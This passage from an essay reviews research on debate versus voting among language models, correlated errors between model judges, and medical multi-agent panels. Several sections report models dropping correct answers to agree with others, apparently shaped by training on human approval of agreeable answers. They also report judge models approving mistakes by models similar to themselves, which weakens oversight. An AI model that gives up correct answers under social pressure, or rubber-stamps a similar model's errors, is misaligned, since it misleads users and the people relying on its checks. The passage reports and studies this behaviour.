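Suppose five copies of a model are asked whether a patient on warfarin may use ibuprofen, where the right answer is no. Each copy answers as if drawing a ball at random from its own urn of three "no" balls and two "yes" balls, so it has a 60% chance of being right. Each copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each one. If four of the answers are "no", every copy's chance of being right rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible sets of answers, the chance stays at 60%.

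Voting does better than this because separate mistakes partly cancel out. An immediate majority vote among the five copies is right about 68% of the time, compared with about 67% if they debate for one round first. Each copy is as accurate after the debate as before, but they have all read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof assumes that each model is, on average, as likely to be right as the models it reads, which is reasonable for identical copies that all read each other. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that only the number of models giving each answer matters, not their reasons. In the urn, "no" and "no, because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding" add the same ball. If the models can recognise a good argument, right answers will persuade more models than wrong ones and accuracy will rise from round to round, but it will fall if confident nonsense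 is more persuasive. The theorem therefore shows that debate among equals improves accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the individual models stayed roughly flat across rounds of debate. They also tried locking in every right answer as soon as a model gave it, which raised the accuracy of Qwen's five-round debate from 71% to 83%. Nobody can do this without already knowing the answers, but it shows how much debate could gain if models kept their right answers. When the researchers used the majority's answer as a substitute for the correct one, the debate's accuracy rose to between 74 and 76%, still slightly below that of the plain vote.

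### Reconsidering alone

A model in a debate reads other answers, but it also gets a second attempt at the question. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested these effects separately. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions, and the researchers took a majority vote in each:

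| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Read the others' answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Read the others' answers and reasons, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full debate scored 1.1 percentage points higher than the first vote, but the copies gained just as much by reconsidering alone, with far fewer tokens, so the gain is not evidence that conversation helped. In the phone experiment by Centola and colleagues, about half of the clinicians' improvement also came from reconsidering their answers.

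The scores were identical because debate, compared with reconsidering alone, corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others. Debate would be worth using if someone could predict which questions it would help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes an attempt to do this using three initial votes. In that study, debate scored slightly higher than voting on average, and many gains and losses again cancelled out. The early votes helped identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where it would help.

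Reading the others' reasons did make the individual copies more accurate. On the disputed questions, they averaged 45.9% after full debate and 42.2% after reconsidering alone. One likely reason the vote didn't improve is that when a copy gives up a wrong answer to join a correct majority, the average rises but the result of the vote stays the same. Also, among the copies that started wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no useful reasons to read because no other copy had the right answer.

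This test was large and careful but covered a narrow case. The copies disagreed on only about a fifth of the questions, so debate had few chances to help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between debate and reconsidering alone was −0.59 to +0.59 points, which rules out a large effect overall but not a difference of nearly three points on the disputed questions.

With smaller models, debate did worse than self-correction in Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 hard questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. They then spent two more rounds either debating or correcting their own work alone before voting. Debate scored 60.7% and self-correction 66.7%, although debate used almost three times as many tokens. Copies that instead read reasoning about unrelated problems scored 65.0%. On 1,017 mathematics problems,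 the score was 63.2% with unrelated reasoning and 58.8% with relevant reasoning.

Irrelevant text worked better than another model's argument, which is a bad sign for debate. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each argument to about 140 tokens to save space, and a model can't check a calculation whose last steps are missing. The result also varied between models. Ministral-3-8B did far worse with debate than with self-correction on the mathematics problems (20.7% against 48.3%), while the differences for Llama-3.1-8B were not statistically significant.

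### Debate against a larger vote

Other studies used the budget saved by skipping debate to collect more votes. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine separate answers, using 23 openly available models. The methods performed about equally on arithmetic, school mathematics and academic questions. On the everyday reasoning questions in CommonsenseQA, the vote won by 80.6% to 78.3%. Both methods produced about the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models also had to read earlier answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, almost all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

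Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical problem that can make debate look worse than it is. A transcript gets longer every round, and if it exceeds the amount of text the software lets a model read, the software silently drops some of it. Before they fixed this, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points, and afterwards the two were level. Other studies with long debates may have the same problem if nobody checked for it.

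In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which tested models even smaller than most of these, debate scored between 2.3 and 5.6 points lower than a vote with the same amount of generated text, though most of those differences were within the margin of error. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) suggests that this kind of result may occur because reading other answers uses up some of a model's limited ability to work on the question. But it also found that a debating group beat a single model that generated a comparable amount of text in one long chain of reasoning. Debate may therefore be a reasonable choice if the alternative is letting one model think for longer, and it looks poor mainly when compared with voting.

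### How right answers get lost

Wynn and colleagues looked at which answers changed during debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Overall, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Three copies of Mistral scored 33.6% on academic questions if they voted immediately and 24.4% if they debated first. For three copies of GPT-4o-mini, debate made almost no difference (81.4% before, 82.2% after).

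A model was most likely to give up a right answer when none of the others agreed with it. A junior doctor may defer to the rest of the board in a similar way, but a language model has no career to protect. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it includes an instruction to treat the other models' reasoning as advice. Training may also matter, because developers often train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, so the lack of a stated accuracy goal doesn't fully explain the problem.

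Debate can make the result of a vote worse when the majority starts with the right answer and too many of those models switch. If only one model has the right answer and abandons it, the result is no worse, because that model would have been outvoted anyway.

Debate can spread mistakes as well as correct them, because a model can be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with an argument. Hao and colleagues selected cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told it that its earlier answer was right, and showed it a wrong answer from one other model. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when it also saw a plausible but false argument. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20% and 37%. The rates would probably be much lower in ordinary debates, because the researchers chose vulnerable cases.

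Two models can persuade each other at the same time. In a debate described in *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), one model correctly identified a shoe in a photograph as an ankle boot, and the other said it was a knee-high boot. After reading each other's reasons, they swapped answers.

Whether debate raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often models lose right answers, how often they correct wrong ones, and how many they had right to begin with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that, if both rates stay constant, a round of debate lowers the average accuracy of individual models whenever it is already above

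correction rate / (correction rate + loss rate)

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test of Qwen on the 100 hard questions, copies with a wrong answer corrected it 18.9% of the time, and copies with a right answer switched to a wrong one 12.9% of the time. At these rates, debate increases the number of right answers only if fewer than about 59% of copies start out right. If 40 of 100 copies start out right, about 5 switch to a wrong answer and 11 others correct theirs, for a total of 46. If 80 start out right, about 10 switch to a wrong answer and 4 others correct theirs, so the total falls to about 74. Debate can therefore reduce accuracy even when models correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandon right ones, because there are more right answers to lose.

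The constant rates are a simplification, because models are strongly influenced by how many other answers agree. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four other answers and controlled how many were right. It answered correctly 6% of the time when none were right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. When only one of the four was right, GPT-4o usually failed to adopt it, much as the student pairs in Berlin often failed to adopt the better of their two answers.

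Debate also makes the final agreement harder to interpret. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test, an average of 90% of the copies gave the most popular answer after debate, compared with 82% after self-correction, but the debaters were right less often. At least one copy had the right answer on 74% of the questions, but the group chose it on only 61%. A user who sees nine out of ten models agree would probably trust them more, even though some of that agreement is false consensus.

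### Where debate did better

MADIAVE is one of the clearer cases in favour of debate. Huang and Caragea asked models to infer unstated properties of 1,610 products, such as a pendant's shape, from a photograph and a short description. They compared a five-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o with a vote among ten separate answers, so both methods used ten calls. They report scores of 87.91% for debate, 86.69% for voting and 85.68% for a single answer.

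Debate's real advantage is probably smaller than 1.2 points, because the 87.91% combines the best round for each product category, which nobody would know in advance. For the full five rounds, the paper reports 86.83% overall, although its category results imply about 87.2%, so debate led by between 0.1 and 0.5 points. On the other hand, debate reached 87.42% after two rounds, beating the vote with four calls, fewer than half as many as the vote used. The researchers didn't match the number of tokens, and the differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Still, debate did at least as well as voting here, unlike in many of the other tests.

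The product task may suit debate because the picture and the text can point to different answers. In one example, two other models were asked which room a curtain belonged in. One chose the living room because the photograph showed a sofa, and the other chose the bedroom because the title said "Room Darkening". After reading this, the first model correctly changed its answer to bedroom. Both models had the same information, but the first had overlooked an important detail until the second pointed it out.

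In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found some benefit from debate among three different models. They gave voting extra answers so that both methods used roughly equal resources. Debate beat the best vote on hard mathematics (65.7% against 64.0%) and graduate-level science (67.5% against 63.3%), but lost on MMLU-Pro (63.7% against 66.2%). The researchers then trained a small program to choose which responses each model would read. With this change, debate beat voting on all three tests, though by only 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. They say this settles whether debate is valuable, but each test had only 100 questions, too few for such a narrow lead to settle much.

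The largest gains for debate come from a study of false information. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some members of a three-model panel a false passage that supported a wrong answer. They compared debate with a vote in which the same number of models had read the passage. The questions covered common sense, facts and moral judgement.

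When one of the three models had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than voting. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misled model sometimes persuaded the two that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three had read the passage, debate beat voting by up to 24 points. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B benefited on all three kinds of question, and Llama-3.3-70B benefited less consistently. When no model had read a false passage, debate and voting were nearly always indistinguishable.

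These debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the votes used fewer than 5,000. But more votes would probably not have helped much when most of the models were misled, just as larger groups do worse on the "wicked cases" in medical diagnosis. A better control would have let the misled models reconsider alone, since a second look might have been enough to make them doubt the passage.

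A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable also raised accuracy by up to 18 points when every model in a debate had read the false passage, and it did no measurable harm when the information was true. Even with debate, a panel whose models had all read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single model that had never seen it. Debate can limit the damage from false information in a file, but keeping it out would help much more.

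### What separates the tasks

The most plausible reason debate works better on some tasks than others is that a model can recognise the right answer when someone explains it. A model can check a sum step by step, or check whether the words "Room Darkening" are in the title. CommonsenseQA is less suited to argument. In one question, about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating", and a model can defend any of these. Wynn and colleagues tested ten teams on CommonsenseQA, and debate lowered the accuracy of all ten.

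The pattern has exceptions. Choi and colleagues found that debate did worst on arithmetic, which should be easy to check, and that it slightly helped Qwen on CommonsenseQA. Whether an answer is easy to check depends on the model as well as the question, because a small model may be unable to follow a correct proof or may copy a wrong number without recalculating.

Whether the initial majority is right also matters, because a minority with the right answer can win a debate but not a vote. On the common-sense questions in Becker's study, true information spread more easily than false information. Giving a true passage to one of three models produced 48 to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one model caused only 25 to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. This is some evidence that right answers can be more persuasive than wrong ones, which is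 necessary for debate to help.

Most of these tests gave every model the same file, so no model had private facts to share. A message could only point out something another model had missed, which that model might also have found by looking again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a small test in which each model saw only part of the evidence, like the doctors in a hidden profile. Debate beat a vote with a smaller budget, but it still scored below random guessing among the four options.

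### Would stronger models debate better?

The matched tests used models well behind the strongest available in late 2026. Many had about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and even the larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, are now old. Hao and colleagues included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, but only in supplementary checks. We should be careful about applying these results to the panels companies now sell.

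Better models are more likely to notice a flaw in an argument, so they may correct more mistakes and lose fewer right answers in a debate. If a model corrected 30% of its wrong answers and lost only 2% of its right ones, debate would raise average accuracy until it reached about 94%. But better models also make fewer mistakes to begin with, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that debate can improve almost nothing if a model already gets nearly everything right on a test.

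It is also risky to predict a new model's behavior from that of older models. When Hao and colleagues asked models to reconsider, on their own, disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer 12% of the time, GPT-4o 37% and Qwen3-Plus 74%. A developer choosing between debate and voting would therefore need to test both on the model they plan to use. The test would need to include questions the model still gets wrong and a condition in which it reconsiders alone.

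## How different must the reviewing models be?

Reviewing models need to make their mistakes on different cases, because a vote can correct one model's mistake only if most of the others get that case right. Using models from different developers does not guarantee this, because the strongest models tend to get the same questions wrong. Weaker models share fewer mistakes with them but make more mistakes overall.

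### What a shared error does to a vote

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if every voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Suppose three reviewers independently decide whether an answer is correct, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With nine such reviewers, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

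Now suppose that 10% of cases fool all three reviewers, perhaps because a rare disease looks exactly like a common one on the scans. Each reviewer still averages 80%, so out of every 100 cases each must get 80 of the other 90 right, or 8/9 of them. If their mistakes on those cases are independent, the majority is right on

(8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9) = 704/729, or 96.6% of them.

Those cases make up 90% of the total, so the majority is right on 0.9 × 96.6% = 86.9% of all cases. Adding reviewers could bring the 96.6% closer to 100%, but if the new reviewers also get the remaining 10% of cases wrong, the majority can't be right on more than 90% of all cases.

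Unanimous verdicts suffer much more than the majority does:

| | Independent mistakes | 10% of cases fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1% |
| Unanimous verdicts | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.8 / 52.0 = 1.5% | 10.1 / 73.3 = 13.8% |

The reviewers now agree more often, and when they agree, they are about nine times as likely to be wrong. These figures assume only two possible answers. With more options, reviewers who make mistakes may choose different wrong answers, so fewer of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

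### The effective number of reviewers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this loss with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation (*r*) of 0 means that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always wrong on the same cases. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their mistakes had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

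The formula describes how much the average of the reviewers' errors varies by chance, not how often their majority is right. Suppose three reviewers each make 20 mistakes in 100 cases, and any two of them are both wrong on 8. The correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 2. If those 8 cases are the same for every pair, the majority is wrong only on those 8 and is right 92% of the time. If they are different for each pair, the majority is wrong on 24 cases and is right 76% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer's 80%.

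### How much models' mistakes overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company.

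Brand names are a poor guide to how different two models are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Random choice is a rather weak baseline, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement on wrong answers also depends on how tempting each wrong option is. Two quite different models may choose the same wrong answer to a trick question. The vote is wrong whether the cause is the question or the models' similarity, but replacing one model with another may not help if the cause is the question.

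Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were. Their measure is like Cohen's kappa but also accounts for each model's accuracy and the probability it gives to each option. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

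Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A reviewer that resembles the model it checks is therefore likely to approve some of the mistakes it would have made itself.

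Newer models' errors seem to overlap at least as much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The errors of frontier models from different developers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

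The overlap also appears in other kinds of work. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

| Study | Reviewers | Error correlation | Effective number |
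|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kohli also estimates that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do, but that comparison is biased against the models because the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people gave. Any mistake that most of them shared was therefore counted as correct.

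All nine models in Kohli's test agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number was just as low, at 2.0, when the models judged pairs of responses with clearer right answers.

A panel can also vote for a wrong answer when one of its members has the right one. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Medical questions show a similar pattern. In twelve comparisons in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), three-model panels scored between 2.9 points lower and 0.6 points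 higher than their best members.

When every model is wrong, no vote can recover the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on 10 of them. Multiple-choice tests probably make panels look safer than they are, because with 50 models answering, one can be right by luck, and the questions people bring to a panel rarely come with options.

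### Mixed teams in debate

Debate among different models scored slightly lower than voting in a test by Ferreira and colleagues, who had found debate among copies of one model no better than voting. They ran the test because different models, even if they share many mistakes, might correct each other better than identical copies do. Each of 80 teams of three different models debated for three rounds, and the researchers compared the result with a vote among nine separate answers, three from each member. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. A repeat with new questions gave nearly the same gap.

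Yet the mixed teams were good at correcting mistakes, overturning a wrong first-round majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. There are several reasons why this advantage, which looks like strong evidence for variety, didn't produce a better score than voting.

Debate also turned some right answers into wrong ones, roughly one for every two wrong answers it corrected. Voting can also correct an early wrong majority if more members vote. When members' answers are right more often than not, two of the first three may still be wrong by chance, but the right answer will usually win among nine.

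The two percentages also come from different sets of questions. When most of a team's three copies of a model answer a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for that model. In a mixed team, two weak models may have outvoted a strong one on a question that is easy for the strong model, and that mistake should be easier to correct. A fairer test would use questions that the members of both kinds of team were equally likely to answer correctly.

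The models' ability mattered more than their variety. Debate accuracy fell from 93.7% for teams of three strong models to 75.6% for teams of three weak ones. Debate clearly beat voting only for the all-strong teams, and by just 0.4 points. Variety did help some weaker teams a great deal. In 19 combinations of team and task, debating teams beat their own best member by at least 10 points. But voting among the same models gained even more in those cases, averaging 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate.

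The models also wrote short biographies, and other models checked the claims in them. Of the claims that could be checked, 64.6% were right when the researchers pooled nine separate biographies, compared with 55.6% after a debate. Part of that difference comes from pooling more text, so the gap is weaker evidence against debate than its size suggests.

### Do role prompts make models different?

Telling copies of a model to play different specialists is much easier than finding models with different weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues tried a version of this by giving models personas, which were short descriptions of a way of thinking, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 points on common-sense questions, compared with a debate without personas. More varied personas recovered some of the loss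 but didn't change how often the models disagreed in their first answers, so they didn't produce the different opinions that a panel needs.

These personas were deliberately strange, and the models were small. The loss was smaller for more capable models, and the role of "cardiologist" suits a heart case better than "Zen master". But other tests also suggest that changing the prompt does little to make models' errors more independent. The effective number of judges stayed at about 2.2 when Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the possible answers, and it fell to 1.9 when the models reasoned step by step. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families.

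A specialist role can still be useful as a checklist. A model assigned the role of pharmacist may check for a drug interaction it would otherwise have skipped. This helps when the model has the relevant information but would overlook it. If the model learned something false about the drug in training, it will probably make the same error as both pharmacist and cardiologist. Giving each role different records or search tools is a more promising way to make the reviewers differ, because it changes the information they have.

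### Combining doctors and models

Doctors are a more obvious source of different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40,762 diagnostic lists from physicians with those of five models on 2,133 written cases. It scored diagnoses by rank, as Barnett and colleagues had for doctors alone, but gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models.

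The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each left the correct diagnosis off their list of five diagnoses in 34 to 54% of cases. A single physician named it in 30 to 38% of the cases a given model missed. When two models were wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. These differences explain how a physician could improve the result even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Today's models miss fewer diagnoses, so a physician may now have less to add.

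The benefit may also disappear when doctors and models see each other's answers. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI system or with their usual resources. The clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% without it. The AI alone scored 90%, so there is no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

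The AI's opinion was also less independent than it looked. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an analysis of 58 cases from this trial, in which the AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly relying on their own opinion.

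Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals record the doctor's and the model's opinions separately and count their shared mistakes before adopting a model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong on 95, the model on 75, and both on 15. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 7 cases, so their errors overlap more than chance would predict. But the model is right on 80 of the 95 cases the doctor gets wrong. The overlap limits how far the hospital can trust an answer because the two agree on it, but the model is still a useful second opinion if somebody can work out who is right when they disagree.

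### The cost of a weaker model

Weaker models can add variety too, because their errors overlap less with those of the strongest models. In Hossain's test, the error correlation between frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07. Whether a weaker model improves a vote depends on the cases where it can change the result.

Suppose two strong models are each right on 90% of cases and both wrong on 6%, which gives a correlation close to that of GPT, Claude and Grok. Then they are both right on 86% of cases and disagree on 8%. If there are two possible answers, a third model can affect the panel's answer only on that 8%. If it is right on half of the disputed cases, the panel scores 90%, the same as either strong model alone. If it is right on 70% of them, the panel scores 91.6%, and if it is right on 30%, the panel scores 88.4%. Cases on which two strong models disagree are probably harder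 than average, so a weaker model that is right 70% of the time overall may be right on less than half of them.

Hossain and colleagues' results show how much depends on the gap in ability. They tested several panels on general responses and on responses judged for safety:

| Panel | Effective number, general | Majority right, general | Effective number, safety | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
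| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All six plus five small models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general responses, the small models were right only 66% of the time on average, compared with 92% for GPT, Claude and Grok. The largest panel had by far the highest effective number, but the three strong models did better alone. On the safety responses, the averages were much closer, at 65% and 71%, and the largest panel did best. However, a lead of 3 points could be partly luck, because there were only 300 safety pairs.

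Chen also found that mixing models of unequal ability was usually a mistake. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, the majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones. In a test of models that were about equally good, three different models scored about 2.7 points higher than three answers from the best single model.

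A developer can reduce the harm from weaker models by giving them less weight. Such weighting may explain why even the weakest model in Zöller's study, which was worse than the average physician, usually improved the combined diagnosis slightly. In Ferreira's mixed teams, weighting votes by past accuracy also increased voting's lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The weights have to come from cases with known answers, preferably similar to the ones the panel will review. Without such cases, a developer could still recheck an answer when a weaker model objects, but not let that model outvote the stronger ones.

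## Do panels of medical models repeat the failures of medical teams?

Panels of medical models often agree without checking the evidence, as medical teams sometimes do, but usually for different reasons. In the largest test so far, the panels were barely more accurate than a single model, and some were less accurate.

### The case for medical panels

*Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* describes Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), a panel of four AI "doctors" and a supervisor. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, when MAC was given only what a doctor would know at a first consultation, its leading diagnosis was right in 34.11% of 302 rare-disease cases (about 103), compared with 19.65% (about 59) for GPT-4 alone.

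MAC also beat Self-Refine, a method in which one model criticises and rewrites its own answer. But as in the comparison with self-consistency, MAC generated more text, so we can't tell how much of its lead would remain if both methods generated the same amount. Rare diseases are also a favourable test for discussion, because there are thousands of possible diagnoses. A model that would never have generated the right one may still identify it once another model proposes it.

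The large gains reported for some other systems have little to do with discussion. *MAP*, a multi-agent system for hospital inpatients, diagnosed 78.10% of cases correctly, compared with 49.30% for the small model LLaMA3-8B. On mental and behavioural disorders, MAP scored 79.86%, compared with 58.64% for a version of LLaMA3-8B with extra training. The paper attributes the gains mainly to components that review the patient's record and supply expert guidance, and to a trained component that records the reasoning. A single model might benefit from the same additions.

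An earlier simulation, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, assigned one of four agents to look for biased reasoning. In one case, the panel found a collapsed lung that the initial reading had missed. The panel did significantly better than humans on the same cases, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the conversation from the model's own ability.

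### Six panels against one model

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested MAC and five other published designs on the same six sets of questions. Three sets were text only (medical licensing exams, research abstracts and hard specialist problems), and three asked about scans or pathology images. The researchers ran each design with four models per question set, for a total of 14,400 panel cases. Each panel used one model for every role, and the researchers compared the panel with that model answering alone.

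Adding up the results for each design gives these totals:

| Design | How it reaches an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | General doctors discuss until a supervisor finds a consensus | 74.3% |
| ColaCare | Specialists answer, a chair combines their views, the specialists review the result and another agent decides | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | A moderator sends easy cases to one model and harder ones to a group | 74.0% |
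| One model alone | A single short answer | 73.7% |
| ReConcile | Doctors read each other's answers, revise their own and vote, with more weight for confident answers | 73.6% |
| MedAgents | The system recruits specialists for each case, who review a chair's report until they agree | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | Safety reviewers check a general doctor's analysis before a final decision | 70.2% |

MAC answered 1,780 of 2,395 questions correctly, only 15 more than the single models. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the panels used much more computation. ColaCare, for example, makes at least eight model calls per case: three opinions, a summary, three reviews and a decision. A simple vote among eight answers would have been a fairer comparison than one short answer.

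The totals combine results that differed by model and type of question. GPT-5.2 alone got 461 of 600 questions right, and all six panels built from it did worse, with between 439 and 458 right. Five of the six panels built from Gemini-3-Flash did better than that model alone, but by at most 10 questions. Five of the six designs beat the single models on the hard specialist problems, but all six did worse than the single models on the research abstracts and the pathology images.

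MAC's lead of 0.6 percentage points is much smaller than its 14-point lead on rare diseases. The newer models leave less to correct, and a multiple-choice question already lists the right answer, so the models don't have to produce it themselves. There was also little discussion. MAC went on to a second round in only 235 of its 2,395 cases, because in the rest the supervisor found a consensus after the first. MDAgents sent about 80% of its cases to a single model, so its score mostly measures that model's performance.

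### Ten ways to fail

A panel can answer correctly even if its members checked nothing, so Zhu and colleagues also examined the panels' conversations. They had GPT-5.2 label the faults it found in 720 conversations, and two clinicians sorted the labels into ten types of failure. An automated auditor running on Gemini-3-Flash then checked for these failures at set points in each panel's work.

To check the auditor, the researchers picked 20 steps that it had flagged for each type of failure and 20 that it had not. Three doctors judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority decided:

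| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flagged steps that doctors confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a finding that is not in the case | 16.63% | 13 |
| Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% | 17 |
| Recruiting the wrong specialties | 22.71% | 19 |
| Giving generic comments in a specialist role | 42.73% | 12 |
| Repeating earlier views | 98.42% | 17 |
| Leaving a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
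| Overruling a minority that was right | 5.11% | 14 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 |
| Ignoring contradictions between members' reasons | 5.48% | 17 |
| Changing the conclusion between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |

The doctors confirmed 152 of the 200 steps the auditor flagged, or 76%, so the auditor is somewhat too strict. They found only six failures among the 200 unflagged steps. But for most types of failure, unflagged steps are far more common in the full set of conversations, so even a low miss rate could mean many missed failures.

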